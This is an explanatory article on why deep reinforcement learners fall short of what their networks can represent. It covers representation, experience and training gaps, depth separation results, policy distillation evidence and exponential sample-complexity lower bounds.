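# Why deep reinforcement learners fall short of what their networks can represent

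## What is the difference between representing a good policy and learning it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make sequences of decisions from the consequences of its own actions. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes those decisions. Engineers have used it to build programs that play board and video games, to control simulated and physical robots, and to improve the reasoning of language models. Training often leaves the network performing well below what it could do with different weights.

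Representational capacity is the range of functions a network can compute as its weights vary, whether or not training can find them. Learnability is whether a given learner reaches a good function with feasible amounts of experience and computation. A system can have high representational capacity but low learnability.

### The learning loop

The agent, the system being trained, interacts with an environment in steps. At each step, the agent picks an action based on the environment's current state, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. This repeats until the episode ends, for instance because the game is over or time runs out. The number of decisions in an episode is its horizon, H. The total reward in an episode is the return, and the agent's task is to maximize the average return.

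*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard test problem, Half-Cheetah, which is a simplified running robot in a physics simulator. The state includes the angles of the robot's six joints, an action sets the torque at each joint, and the reward favours running fast. The agent has to find the correct torques by trying some and seeing how the robot moves, because no teacher supplies them.

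A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Here the policy is a neural network that takes the state as a list of numbers and outputs the probabilities. A value function gives the expected future reward from a state if the agent follows a given policy from then on. A value function that also takes an action as input is usually written Q(s, a), and gives the expected future reward after taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Many algorithms also discount the future by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a little below 1.

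The network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector. Every layer but the last then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A modest network with 17 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and one output has 70,657 adjustable numbers. Each setting of those numbers gives one function, and the function class is the set of all these functions. Training picks one function from the class that the architecture fixes.

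Training searches for good weights by gradient steps. A loss function measures how badly the network does on a batch of data. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and all the weights move a short distance that way. This repeats, often millions of times. Each step depends only on the slope at the current weights, so training doesn't survey the full range of functions the network can represent.

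### Two families of algorithm

Value-based methods learn Q and derive the behaviour from it. An agent with the exact Q of the best policy could act perfectly by taking the highest-valued action in every state. These methods learn Q using the Bellman equation, which equates the value of an action with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Suppose the network currently values an action at 5, and the agent takes it, receives a reward of 1, and lands in a state whose best action the network values at 6. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and a gradient step moves the 5 towards 6.4. Training a value estimate towards a target built from value estimates is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn before the episode ends, but if the 6 was wrong, the error passes into the new estimate, and the target shifts whenever the weights do. With neural networks the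 estimates can diverge, as Vernade and colleagues point out, and Bista's textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the practical pitfalls the assumption that convergence results for tables of values carry over to networks. The best-known value-based method, the deep Q-network (DQN), gathers data by usually taking the action it currently values most, but taking a random one with some small probability ε.

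Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions that led to high returns more likely and the others less so. The policy gradient theorem gives the exact direction of the update as the average of Q(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s) over the states and actions that the current policy π visits, where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the weights. For example, if a single state has two equally likely actions worth 10 and 4, their average is 7, and the better action scores +3 against that baseline. If one adjustable number sets the odds between them, a step of size 0.1 after sampling the better action raises its probability from 50% to about 54%. REINFORCE, the simplest of these algorithms, uses observed returns in place of the unknown Q, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far one update can move the policy. Actor-critic methods train a second network to estimate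 Q, an idea taken from value-based methods. Language models are also trained with policy gradients, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes the case where the model's whole output counts as one action and an automatic checker marks it right or wrong. In all of these methods the average is taken over actions that the current policy samples, so an action with a probability of one in a million will hardly ever be included, however good it is.

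### What the universal approximation theorem leaves open

The usual reason for optimism about neural networks is the universal approximation theorem, which several mathematicians proved in different versions in the late 1980s. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region of inputs, and any tolerance ε greater than zero. Then some network with a single hidden layer stays within ε of f everywhere in the region:

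|f(x) − Σᵢ cᵢ σ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)| < ε

Here σ is the nonlinear function in the hidden units, and the result holds for any continuous σ that is not a polynomial. With one input, for example, ReLU(kx) − ReLU(kx − 1) is zero for negative x, rises to 1 over a distance of 1/k, and stays there. A sum of many such sloped steps, shifted and scaled, can approximate any continuous curve as closely as one likes.

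If a network's Q-values are within ε of the optimal Q for every state and action, the action it ranks highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one. Over the discounted future, these losses add up to at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 200ε at γ = 0.99. That multiple is large, but ε can be arbitrarily small, so a network with a nearly optimal policy exists whenever the optimal Q is continuous.

The theorem does not give the size of that network. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the classical results qualitative because they give no rate at which the error falls as units are added. The theorem also takes f as given at every point of the region, while a learner has only a finite number of noisy observations at the points it visited.

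A proof that a network can represent a good policy also does not address whether training will find it. The loss is generally a non-convex function of the weights, with many local minima, and Jiao and colleagues note that reaching a point where the slope is zero does not by itself bound how far the loss is from its lowest value. Analyses that weigh a network's size against the amount of data commonly assume that training finds the exact minimum, without specifying how.

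The distinction applies even without neural networks. In a small problem, an agent can keep a table with a separate Q-value for every state and action, and this table can represent any value function exactly. The agent still needs experience to learn the right values. As Vernade and colleagues explain, the classical proof that Q-learning converges requires the agent to visit every state–action pair infinitely often.

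### Splitting the gap

When Vernade and colleagues train an actor-critic agent on Half-Cheetah, it learns to run within about 200,000 steps and then levels off. It may level off because the robot cannot run any faster, because the network cannot represent a faster gait, because the agent has never found one, or because it has found one but training failed to retain it.

Comparing four policies separates these cases. One is the optimal policy, with no restriction on how anyone represents it. Another is the best policy in the network's function class. Then comes the policy that an ideal learner would select from that class, given only the experience gathered so far and unlimited computation; call it the best-supported policy. Last is the policy that training actually produced. The distance from the optimal return to the learned return is the sum of three gaps:

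- the representation gap, from the optimal policy to the best in the class;
- the experience gap, from the best in the class to the best-supported policy;
- the training gap, from the best-supported policy to the learned one.

The sum is exact, because each gap begins where the previous one ends. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

| Policy | Return (invented) | Gap from the row above |
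|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 100 | |
| Best in the function class | 98 | 2 (representation) |
| Best-supported by the experience | 60 | 38 (experience) |
| Learned | 30 | 30 (training) |

Suppose a game offers 100 points. Two screens look so alike that the network cannot treat them differently, so it loses 2 points. Another 38 points lie behind a locked door that the agent has never opened, and its recorded episodes contain no information about what is there. The remaining 60 points all appear in the record, but the trained network reliably collects only half of them. The learner falls 70 points short, and a larger network that changed nothing else could recover only the 2 points in the representation gap. This gap is zero when the correct answer lies in the class of functions the network can represent. The problem is then called realisable, and much of the theory assumes this from the start.

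The delicate term is the best-supported policy, since it depends on what counts as ideal use of the data. An ideal learner can do better than replay the best episode on record, for example by joining the opening of one episode to the ending of another. It also has to allow for luck. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020)

 asks in its title, pessimism here meaning a deliberate markdown of actions with few recorded outcomes. The paper divides the shortfall of a policy learned from fixed data into spurious correlation, intrinsic uncertainty and optimisation error. Spurious correlation arises when an action looks best only because its few recorded outcomes were lucky. Careful use of the data can reduce that mistake, so it belongs in the training gap, while uncertainty that no method could remove from the same data belongs in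 the experience gap. The training gap can even be negative, if a flawed learner happens on a policy better than the evidence justified.

Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, separates experience from training in much the same way, and estimates the middle policy from the highest returns the agent has collected. He compares the agent to a person learning to build houses, who may never find a good design, or may find one and be unable to build it again.

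The three gaps describe one moment in training, but they interact because most algorithms gather new experience with the current policy. Learning therefore depends on coverage, which is how much probability that policy gives to the states and actions that good behaviour requires. In the invented game, an agent that collects 30 points seldom reaches the locked door. If better training raises its score to 55, it reaches the door often and eventually opens it, and its experience then supports a policy worth 85. The gaps are now 2, 13 and 30. The training gap is the same size as before, and the whole benefit of better training appears as a smaller experience gap.

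Supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labelled with the right answers, has a similar decomposition but without this feedback. It consists of approximation error, from the limits of the class; statistical or estimation error, from having a finite sample; and optimisation error, from stopping short of the best fit. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) added optimisation error to the trade-off between approximation and estimation error, and showed that in large-scale problems the amount of computation the optimiser needs changes the balance. But the network's mistakes don't change the data. A classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog still receives the same photographs in the next round, each with its correct label. In reinforcement learning, the reward evaluates only the action the agent took, and changing the policy changes the states the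 agent reaches. Another million episodes from a policy that never opens the door would leave the 38 points unchanged.

Jiao and colleagues extend the supervised split to reinforcement learning methods that repeatedly fit Q to recorded transitions. They assume that the data comes from a stationary process, and they add a constant C that compares how often later policies visit each state and action with how often each appears in the data. For one such method, their upper bound on the loss in value multiplies the fitting error by 2γ√C/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 and with perfectly matched data, where C = 1, the factor is 19,800. This is a worst case, and practical losses may be far smaller. If the data omits a region that those policies reach, C becomes infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, however well the network fits the data.

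## How large a network does a good policy need?

The universal approximation theorem guarantees that some network comes close to the optimal policy, but it doesn't limit how large that network must be. If the network is too large for any computer, a representation gap remains however much experience the agent gathers. The size needed depends on how the network's units are arranged in layers and on whether it has to compute a policy, a value function or a model of the environment.

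### Expressive efficiency

Expressive efficiency compares the sizes that two architectures need in order to compute the same functions. Cohen, Sharir and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis and Design of Convolutional Networks via Hierarchical Tensor Decompositions*, define it by two conditions. Architecture A is expressively efficient with respect to architecture B if:

- A can replicate any function that B computes, at a size at most proportional to B's;
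- for some functions that A computes, the size B needs grows faster than in proportion to A's.

The efficiency is complete if almost all of A's functions meet the second condition, meaning that weights drawn from a continuous distribution give such a function with probability 1.

Depth provides the standard example. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, starts from the tent map, which takes a number between 0 and 1 and returns another:

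f(x) = 2x if x ≤ 1/2, and 2(1 − x) if x > 1/2

The tent function rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so its graph has two linear pieces. Three ReLU units compute it as f(x) = ReLU(2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)). If the output feeds into a second copy of the same three units, then as x runs from 0 to 1, the second copy receives every value from 0 to 1 and then the same values in reverse. The combined graph therefore has two tents, made of four linear pieces. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so k copies give 2ᵏ. A deep network can stack these copies with no more than two units in any layer.

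In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit contributes one kink, at the input where its ReLU switches on, and the output layer only adds the units together. With d units the graph has at most d + 1 pieces, so matching k tents exactly takes at least 2ᵏ − 1 units. For k = 20 the graph has 1,048,576 pieces, so the shallow network needs at least 1,048,575 hidden units, while the deep network needs 60 units in 40 layers.

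Allowing the shallow network to approximate the deep function does not greatly reduce the number of hidden units it needs. The deep function alternates between 0 and 1 at 2²⁰ evenly spaced points, and suppose the shallow network's output only has to fall on the correct side of 1/2 at each one. A graph with t pieces can cross 1/2 at most 2t − 1 times, and Telgarsky shows that it therefore gets at least a fraction (n − 4t)/3n of n alternating points wrong. A shallow network with 131,071 hidden units, an eighth of the number needed to match the deep function exactly, still misclassifies at least one point in six.

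The example is extreme because at k = 20 the function has slopes of more than a million. Proving a similar separation for well-behaved functions is much harder. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) shows that, beyond a small fixed depth, such a proof would have to overcome the natural-proofs barrier, a known obstacle in circuit theory. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that Telgarsky's theorem concerns approximation and does not guarantee that training would find the deep solution.

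*On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* (Cohen, Sharir and Shashua, 2015) studies convolutional arithmetic circuits, image-processing networks that combine neighbouring patches of the input by multiplying. It proves that almost every function a deep circuit can compute needs at least r^(N/2) channels in a circuit with one hidden layer, where N is the number of input patches and r is the smaller of two width settings. With 64 patches and r = 2, that is about 4.3 billion channels. The proof relies on the multiplication. For networks with ReLU units and max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each region, *Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions* (2016) proves only that depth has this advantage for some functions.

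A richer function class helps an agent only if the agent needs some of the extra functions. There is some reason to expect that it does in reinforcement learning, because an environment applies the same transition rule at every step, much as Telgarsky's network applies the same tent function repeatedly.

### Is the model, the policy or the value function hardest to represent?

The model of an environment consists of its transition rule, which gives the next state, and its reward rule. Model-based agents learn these rules and plan with them. DQN, PPO and other model-free methods learn a policy, a value function or both, without predicting the next state.

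Dong, Luo and Ma (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment in which a simple model leads to an extremely complicated policy. The state s is a number from 0 up to 1. Action 0 moves the agent to 2s and action 1 moves it to 2s + 2⁻ᴴ, and both keep only the fractional part of the result. The horizon H is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, or roughly the number of steps over which future rewards matter. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever s is at least 1/2, and loses a small amount of reward whenever it takes action 1. For each action, the transition rule has at most three linear pieces.

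In binary, doubling shifts every digit one place to the left, and the reward is the first digit after the point. Suppose H = 4 and s = 0.10110. Action 0 leads to 0.0110, while action 1 also adds 1/16 and leads to 0.0111. After three more shifts, the extra 1 becomes the first digit, and its reward exceeds the penalty for action 1 even after discounting. The best policy therefore takes action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 of s is 0. That digit alternates between 0 and 1 as s increases across the interval, so the policy has 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces. With H = 4, there are 32 pieces. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, H is 100 and there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰.

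Any piecewise linear policy that earns at least 92% of the optimal return also needs a number of pieces exponential in H. Networks whose depth is fixed and whose width grows only polynomially with H therefore can't represent such a policy. Networks with about H layers may be able to, since they can double s once per layer.

Dong and colleagues also checked how common such environments are. They drew 1,000 at random, each with a horizon of 10 and a transition rule of at most four pieces per action, and found that 8.6% had an optimal policy with more than 100 pieces. With a second generator, designed to make the transition rule fluctuate more, 68.7% had an optimal policy with more than 1,000 pieces. So the effect does not require a hand-picked example, although the state in all of these environments is a single number.

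The number of linear pieces is a natural measure of complexity for ReLU networks with one input, but not for functions in general. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) instead uses Boolean circuits, which are made of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. A function counts as simple if circuits of some fixed depth can compute it with a number of gates polynomial in n, the number of input bits.

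The main construction has a state of n bits and a pointer that moves along them. At each step the agent either flips the bit under the pointer or advances the pointer, so the model is simple. Once the bits match a target pattern and the pointer has reached the end, the agent earns 1 for every step that remains. But the best possible return depends on how many bits are wrong, because each one takes a step to correct. A circuit that computed the optimal Q could be adapted to decide whether most of the bits are wrong. This is the majority function, which fixed-depth circuits need exponentially many gates to compute. The proof does not rely on any unproved conjecture, and it also covers nearly all versions in which flips work only under randomly drawn conditions.

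However, neural networks don't have the same difficulty with majority. Each unit already sums its inputs, so a network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can count how many bits are wrong. Feng and Zhong (2023) raise this objection in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* and give two constructions that answer it.

Their first construction uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a given logical formula true. The state contains the formula, a current assignment and a step counter. On the first move, the agent can give up for a guaranteed reward of 0.5. Otherwise it sets the variables one by one, and earns 1 if the finished assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Representing the model only requires changing one variable at a time and checking a finished assignment.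 But the optimal first move is to continue if a satisfying assignment exists and give up otherwise, so representing the optimal policy means solving an NP-complete problem, one of the hardest among problems whose solutions are quick to check. The same is true of the optimal value function.

In the second construction, the optimal policy is easier to compute than the value function. The state contains a Boolean circuit and a list of its gates' outputs, all unknown at the start. Each action evaluates one gate, and the agent earns a reward if the last gate's output is true. An optimal policy can pick any gate whose inputs are known, because the environment stores the intermediate results. The value of the starting state depends on the circuit's final output, which a value network has to compute in a single pass.

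Feng and Zhong consider networks with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width and limited numerical precision. These networks can represent the model in both environments, the policy only in the circuit environment, and the value function in neither. The impossibility results assume two widely held conjectures, that TC⁰ does not include all of NP and that it does not include every problem solvable in polynomial time. TC⁰ is the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits with majority gates can solve.

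This order, with the model easiest to represent and the value function hardest, holds for these environments but not for all. Dong and colleagues note that the model can also be more complicated than the policy or the value function. For example, a robot's camera may show a busy street whose traffic is very hard to predict but doesn't affect the reward. The model has to predict the traffic, while the policy and the value function can ignore it.

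Both later papers tested the order on simulated robots, including Half-Cheetah. Zhu and colleagues trained agents in five environments with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used actor-critic method. They then fitted small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, to the transitions, rewards and Q-values along the agents' trajectories. In every environment, the relative error was much larger for the Q-values than for the transitions or rewards. Feng and Zhong used TD3, another actor-critic method, in four environments and added the policy to the comparison. Across several network sizes and datasets of 30,000 to 300,000 examples, the error was largest for the Q-values, smaller for the policy, and smallest for the transitions and rewards.

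These experiments support the order for small networks, but they do not show that the agents' networks were unable to represent Q. The exact optimal Q is unknown in these environments, so both teams used the Q that their trained agents learned. A neural network produced those values, so a network of that size can represent them exactly. The fitting errors also include any error that arises because training did not find the best weights.

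### Evidence that capacity is often ample

Dong and colleagues looked for a realistic environment in which a large enough network could not represent the optimal Q-function, but found none. They tried several demanding robot tasks, including turning a cube in a simulated hand. With enough samples, SAC produced networks that matched the best known performance. Adding a planner sped up learning but did not improve performance further once SAC had converged.

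Copying trained agents gives a more direct estimate of how large a network a good policy needs. In policy distillation, a trained network (the teacher) plays the game, and a second network (the student) learns from a record of that play to reproduce the teacher's choices. The student does not have to discover a good policy itself. If it plays as well as the teacher, a network of its size can represent a policy that good.

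In *Policy Distillation* (2015), Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues applied this to DQN agents on ten Atari games. They turned the teacher's Q-values into probabilities that strongly favour the best action, and trained the student to match them. To test whether students had just memorised sequences of moves, they started the test games from positions that human experts had reached. On average, students with 25% of the teacher's parameters outscored the teacher, and students with 7% roughly matched it. The smallest students, with 4% (62,000 parameters), averaged 84% of the teacher's score.

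Yet when earlier researchers trained a smaller DQN directly on the games, it scored considerably lower than the full-sized one. The copying results suggest that the smaller network could represent a better policy than the one it learned. Rusu and colleagues suggest that Q-learning needs spare capacity because the same network has to represent a series of policies on the way to the final one, though they did not test this. The experiment also did not test whether a small network can represent policies better than the teacher's. On some games, such as Ms. Pac-Man, DQN played below human level, and a stronger policy might need a larger network.

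A side experiment compared learning a policy with learning a value function. A student trained to match the teacher's Q-values under a squared-error loss reached only 34% of the teacher's score on Breakout, while one trained to match the probabilities reached 95%. Both students had the teacher's architecture, so both had the capacity to copy it perfectly. The choice of action often depends on very small differences between Q-values, and squared error gives those differences little weight.

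Later work used even smaller networks. In *Real-time Policy Distillation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun and Fazli (2019) trained teacher and student at the same time, and students as small as 1.7% of the teacher's size matched its performance in most Atari games.

A network's failure to copy a teacher is harder to interpret than its success. *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026) describes compressed driving networks that had lost some of their skill and were then trained on a teacher's actions. With the teacher, loss, optimiser and training budget held fixed, the networks recovered either part or all of the lost behaviour, depending only on which driving situations the training states came from. The partial recoveries alone could have suggested that the networks were too small.

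The same caution applies to experiments that shrink a network and retrain it. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) reports such a test for a method that learns a reward function and a policy from expert demonstrations. Halving the reward network's width from 256 to 128 units lowered the average return only from about 4,170 to 4,110, while shrinking the policy network reduced performance substantially. This fits the idea that rewards are easier to represent than policies, but the smaller policy network may also have been harder to train.

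Other studies compress the network's learned features instead of the network itself. In *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, Todorov and Sabatelli (2026) placed a fixed matrix between the agent's encoder, which turns the state into several hundred features, and the output layers, which compute actions and values. The matrix reduces the features to k numbers. On simple control problems, k = 2 was enough to match the unrestricted agent, while k = 1 led to clearly worse results or outright failure. On Atari games and simulated robots, learning failed when k was too small and recovered above a threshold that varied by task but was always far below the encoder's width. One agent handling ten robot-arm tasks did slightly better with k = 24 than with no restriction.

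Todorov and Sabatelli prove that the restriction causes no loss if the optimal value is a linear function of the features and k is at least the rank of that function. But k limits only how many numbers the encoder outputs, not how much computation it does to produce them. A powerful enough encoder could compute the optimal value and output it as a single number. The results show that the final features can be compact, but not how large the encoder has to be.

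Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *From Parameters to Behaviors*, found similar redundancy in the weights of policy networks for continuous control. They compressed the space of weights by up to five orders of magnitude and kept most of the behaviours it could express. Each point in the compressed space still represents a full-sized network, so the finding concerns how much useful policies differ from one another and does not show that a tiny network could carry one out.

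*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) shows that a small change to a language model can reproduce most of the gain from reinforcement learning. A student model learned from a teacher that had gone through reinforcement learning. Its only trainable parts were steering vectors, one per controlled layer, each of which adds the same offset to its layer's activity for every input. The student recovered over 85% of the teacher's gain. When the gap between student and teacher was larger, training all the weights worked best, followed by low-rank changes to the weights and then steering vectors. A larger gap requires corrections that depend on the input, which a fixed offset cannot supply.

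### Where representation does bind

Missing memory is the clearest limit. Suppose a sign at the start of a corridor shows whether the agent should turn left or right at the far end, where the sign is no longer visible, and both directions are equally common. A network that receives only the current view has the same input at the junction in both cases, so it chooses correctly at most half the time, however many units it has. The agent needs a memory, or an input that includes earlier observations.

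Atari games have the same problem in practice. One frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, and the DQN agents that Rusu and colleagues copied take several consecutive frames as input. Those frames show the ball's direction, but nothing that happened before them. Feng and Zhong observe that when the agent sees only part of the state, the optimal policy may depend on the full history even though the environment's rules remain simple.

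What a network can represent can also limit its policy when it has too few layers for a computation whose steps must happen in order. Dong and colleagues provide an experimental example, though a less clear-cut one. They trained DQN, using networks with a single hidden layer, on one of their randomly generated environments. Even with 16,384 hidden units and a million episodes, DQN fell short of the optimal return. When the agent also used a learned model to look three steps ahead before each move, with DQN's Q-values estimating the return from there, it became nearly optimal. In their theory, each step of lookahead doubles the number of pieces the policy can have, just as each further copy of the tent map doubles the pieces in Telgarsky's network.

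DQN's network was too small to represent the optimal Q exactly in this environment but large enough to represent the optimal policy, which complicates Dong and colleagues' explanation that DQN failed because of limited expressive power. The optimal Q, which DQN tries to learn, has about 40,000 pieces, while the optimal policy has only 765. The network's hidden layer of 16,384 units allows up to 16,385. Some setting of the weights would therefore have ranked the actions correctly in every state, but DQN did not find it. Dong and colleagues also tried a deeper architecture that imitates repeated planning steps and can represent such a Q-function, but they found it hard to train even in this small environment.

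## How much experience is needed when the right answer is already in the class?

A network that can represent a good policy can also represent a vast number of bad ones, and the agent must use its experience to tell them apart. Sample complexity is the number of examples or episodes a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. In supervised learning, it grows slowly with the size of the function class. In reinforcement learning, it can grow exponentially with the horizon, which is the number of decisions in an episode, even when a very simple class contains the exact answer.

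### The price of a richer class

A richer class lowers approximation error, but it also contains more functions that fit a small sample by luck. Suppose a class F has |F| functions, and each prediction incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Take one function, fixed before anyone sees the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its average loss on n independent examples differs from its true average by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²). Adding this up over the whole class gives 2|F|exp(−2nε²), which is no more than δ when

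n ≥ ln(2|F|/δ) / (2ε²)

With this many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every function in the class has a measured loss within ε of its true loss. When that holds, the function with the lowest measured loss has a true loss at most 2ε above the lowest in the class.

A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 11.1 million, so the formula gives a requirement of about 2.2 billion examples at ε = δ = 0.05.

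Real networks need far fewer examples. Image classifiers with about 25 million weights generalise well from 1.3 million labelled photographs, while the formula would require some 55 billion. Its estimate is so high because it treats every setting of the weights alike, including those that memorise noise. A refined version divides δ unequally, giving larger shares to functions with short descriptions in a code fixed in advance. For a function described in b bits, b × ln 2 then replaces ln|F|. A trained network that compresses to 10,000 bits needs about 1.4 million examples at the same ε and δ, however many weights it has. The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of effective capacity, which also depends on which functions training tends to pick from those that fit the data.

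### One hidden reward

Suppose a game has 50 decisions with two actions at each, and every sequence of actions leads to a different ending. The states then form a binary tree with 2⁵⁰ endings, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the others give nothing. If the agent considers only policies that play a fixed sequence of actions, there are 2⁵⁰ policies, and the supervised formula would give a sample size of about 7,700 examples. But the agent has to try half of the sequences on average before it finds the reward, which takes about 560 trillion episodes. *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, a blog post on open problems in the field, gives this as the standard example of a small policy class that is hard to learn.

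The supervised formula fails here because an episode of this game scores only the policy that plays exactly those 50 actions, whereas one labelled photograph can be used to score every classifier in the class. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that for an arbitrary environment with a simulator, sample complexity depends on the policy class's spanning capacity, which is roughly the number of state–action pairs its policies can collectively reach in the worst environment. If the class consists of fixed action sequences with two choices at each step, spanning capacity grows as 2ᴴ, where H is the episode length.

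Good features do not remove the difficulty. A feature is a number computed from the state and action, and a linear function multiplies each feature by a weight and sums the results, as the last layer of a network does. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) use the same tree with a single feature, which is +1 for one action and −1 for the other. With one weight per level, a linear function represents the optimal policy exactly. The agent has only 50 signs to learn, but each unrewarded episode rules out only one combination of them. In a harder version, every state has a unique best action and the features separate it from the alternative by a clear margin, which would make a classification problem easy. The number of episodes needed is still exponential in the smaller of H and the number of features, d.

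A nearly perfect representation of the value function can be just as unhelpful. Suppose each state's features are a random direction in d dimensions. Random directions in high dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a d proportional to H/δ² is enough to keep the overlap between any two of the 2ᴴ directions below δ. At each level, let the weights equal the features of the state that leads to the reward. The linear function is then about 1 at that state and within δ of 0 at all the others, so its error is at most about δ everywhere. But the agent does not know which direction to use, and it learns almost nothing about the other endings from visiting one, because any overlap is smaller than the approximation error. Du and colleagues prove that the agent needs a number of episodes at least proportional to the smaller of 2ᴴ and exp(dδ²/16). For H = 50 and δ = 0.1, the two are equal at about 55,000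 features.

These bounds hold even if the agent knows the transition rule and can start from any state, so being better at reaching states would not help. They also apply to neural networks, because a class that includes all the linear functions gives the agent at least as many possibilities to rule out. Du and colleagues argue that the construction is not contrived, because almost any random choice of features produces it. That argument supports the features but not the reward scheme, which is still extreme because the agent can find only one reward and gets no earlier hint of it.

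Imitation learning, in which the agent sees an expert's episodes, avoids the search. In the one-feature game, a single demonstration reveals all 50 signs. More generally, when the optimal policy is linear in the features, each level of the game becomes a classification problem with the expert's actions as labels. The number of examples needed for simple copying then grows only polynomially, as some fixed power of quantities such as H and d. The optimal policy and the class are the same with or without demonstrations, so the exponential difference comes entirely from the information in the data.

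### When the value function is exactly linear

The construction with random directions relies on a small approximation error. Without that error, a linear Q-function is easy to learn in a deterministic environment. The agent keeps track of all the weight vectors consistent with its experience and follows the one that predicts the highest return. If it receives that return, it has acted optimally. Otherwise, it gains a new linear equation that removes at least one dimension from the set of remaining candidates, which can happen at most d times.

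*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) settled a long-open question by proving that exact linearity is no longer enough when rewards are random. Even with a simulator that can start from any state, a learner can need a number of queries exponential in the smaller of d and H. In the paper's construction, each state offers exponentially many actions with nearly perpendicular features, and the unknown weight vector matches one of them. At the last step, the right action is better than the others by only an exponentially small amount, and random rewards hide the difference.

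This suggests that learning might be feasible if the best action were always clearly better than the next best. Such an optimality gap does let an agent with a simulator learn from polynomially many samples. But *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) proves that an agent that has to play each episode from the start can still need exponentially many. In the paper's environment, the agent learns about the secret action only by taking it or by reaching the last step. There are exponentially many actions, and each one except the secret action ends the useful part of the episode at least half the time. With a horizon of 50, fewer than one episode in 500 trillion reaches the last step without the secret action. An agent with a simulator can start at the last step and recover the weights by ordinary linear regression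 on the rewards.

Both constructions need exponentially many actions, which few games have. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) reduces the number to about the smaller of d^(1/4) and H^(1/2), but the exponent in the lower bound shrinks to the same order. With d = 10,000 features and a horizon of H = 100, both expressions equal 10, and 2¹⁰ is about a thousand queries, ignoring the theorem's unspecified constants. The result therefore rules out a general polynomial guarantee, but it does not show that a problem of that size is intractable. For a fixed number of actions A, the paper's planner needs a number of queries polynomial in (dH/δ)ᴬ, where δ is the permitted loss of return. It works when the optimal state values are linear, or when the optimal Q is linear and the transitions are deterministic.

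### Assumptions that make learning feasible

The most common remedy is to assume more about the function class. Realisability requires only that the class contain the final answer, but a bootstrapping algorithm must also fit intermediate targets. Bellman completeness requires the class to contain those targets too. For every function f in the class, the class must also contain the function that gives the immediate reward plus the expected value, as estimated by f, of the best next action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as requiring that the targets never leave the class.

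A two-state example shows how learning can fail without completeness. State A always leads to state B, state B leads back to itself, and there are no rewards. The learner estimates the value as w in state A and 2w in state B, adjusting only w. The correct value is 0 in both states, so the problem is realisable with w = 0. With γ = 0.99, the target in both states is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, but no single w gives equal nonzero values in A and B. If both states appear equally often in the data, each round of least squares multiplies w by 1.188. Starting from w = 1, w grows to about 31 after 20 rounds, and more data would not help. With a separate number for each state, the class would be complete, and the same procedure would shrink the error by 1% per round.

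Completeness also helps the learner separate error from noise. The squared difference between an estimate and a sampled target mixes the estimate's error with the randomness of the next state. Two independent next states sampled from the same state would separate them, but an agent in a large environment may never see the same state twice. A complete class contains the average target, so the learner can also fit that average and subtract the noise left over from the fit. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) notes that for linear functions, completeness and sufficiently exploratory data keep the number of samples needed manageable, although the computation may still be hard.

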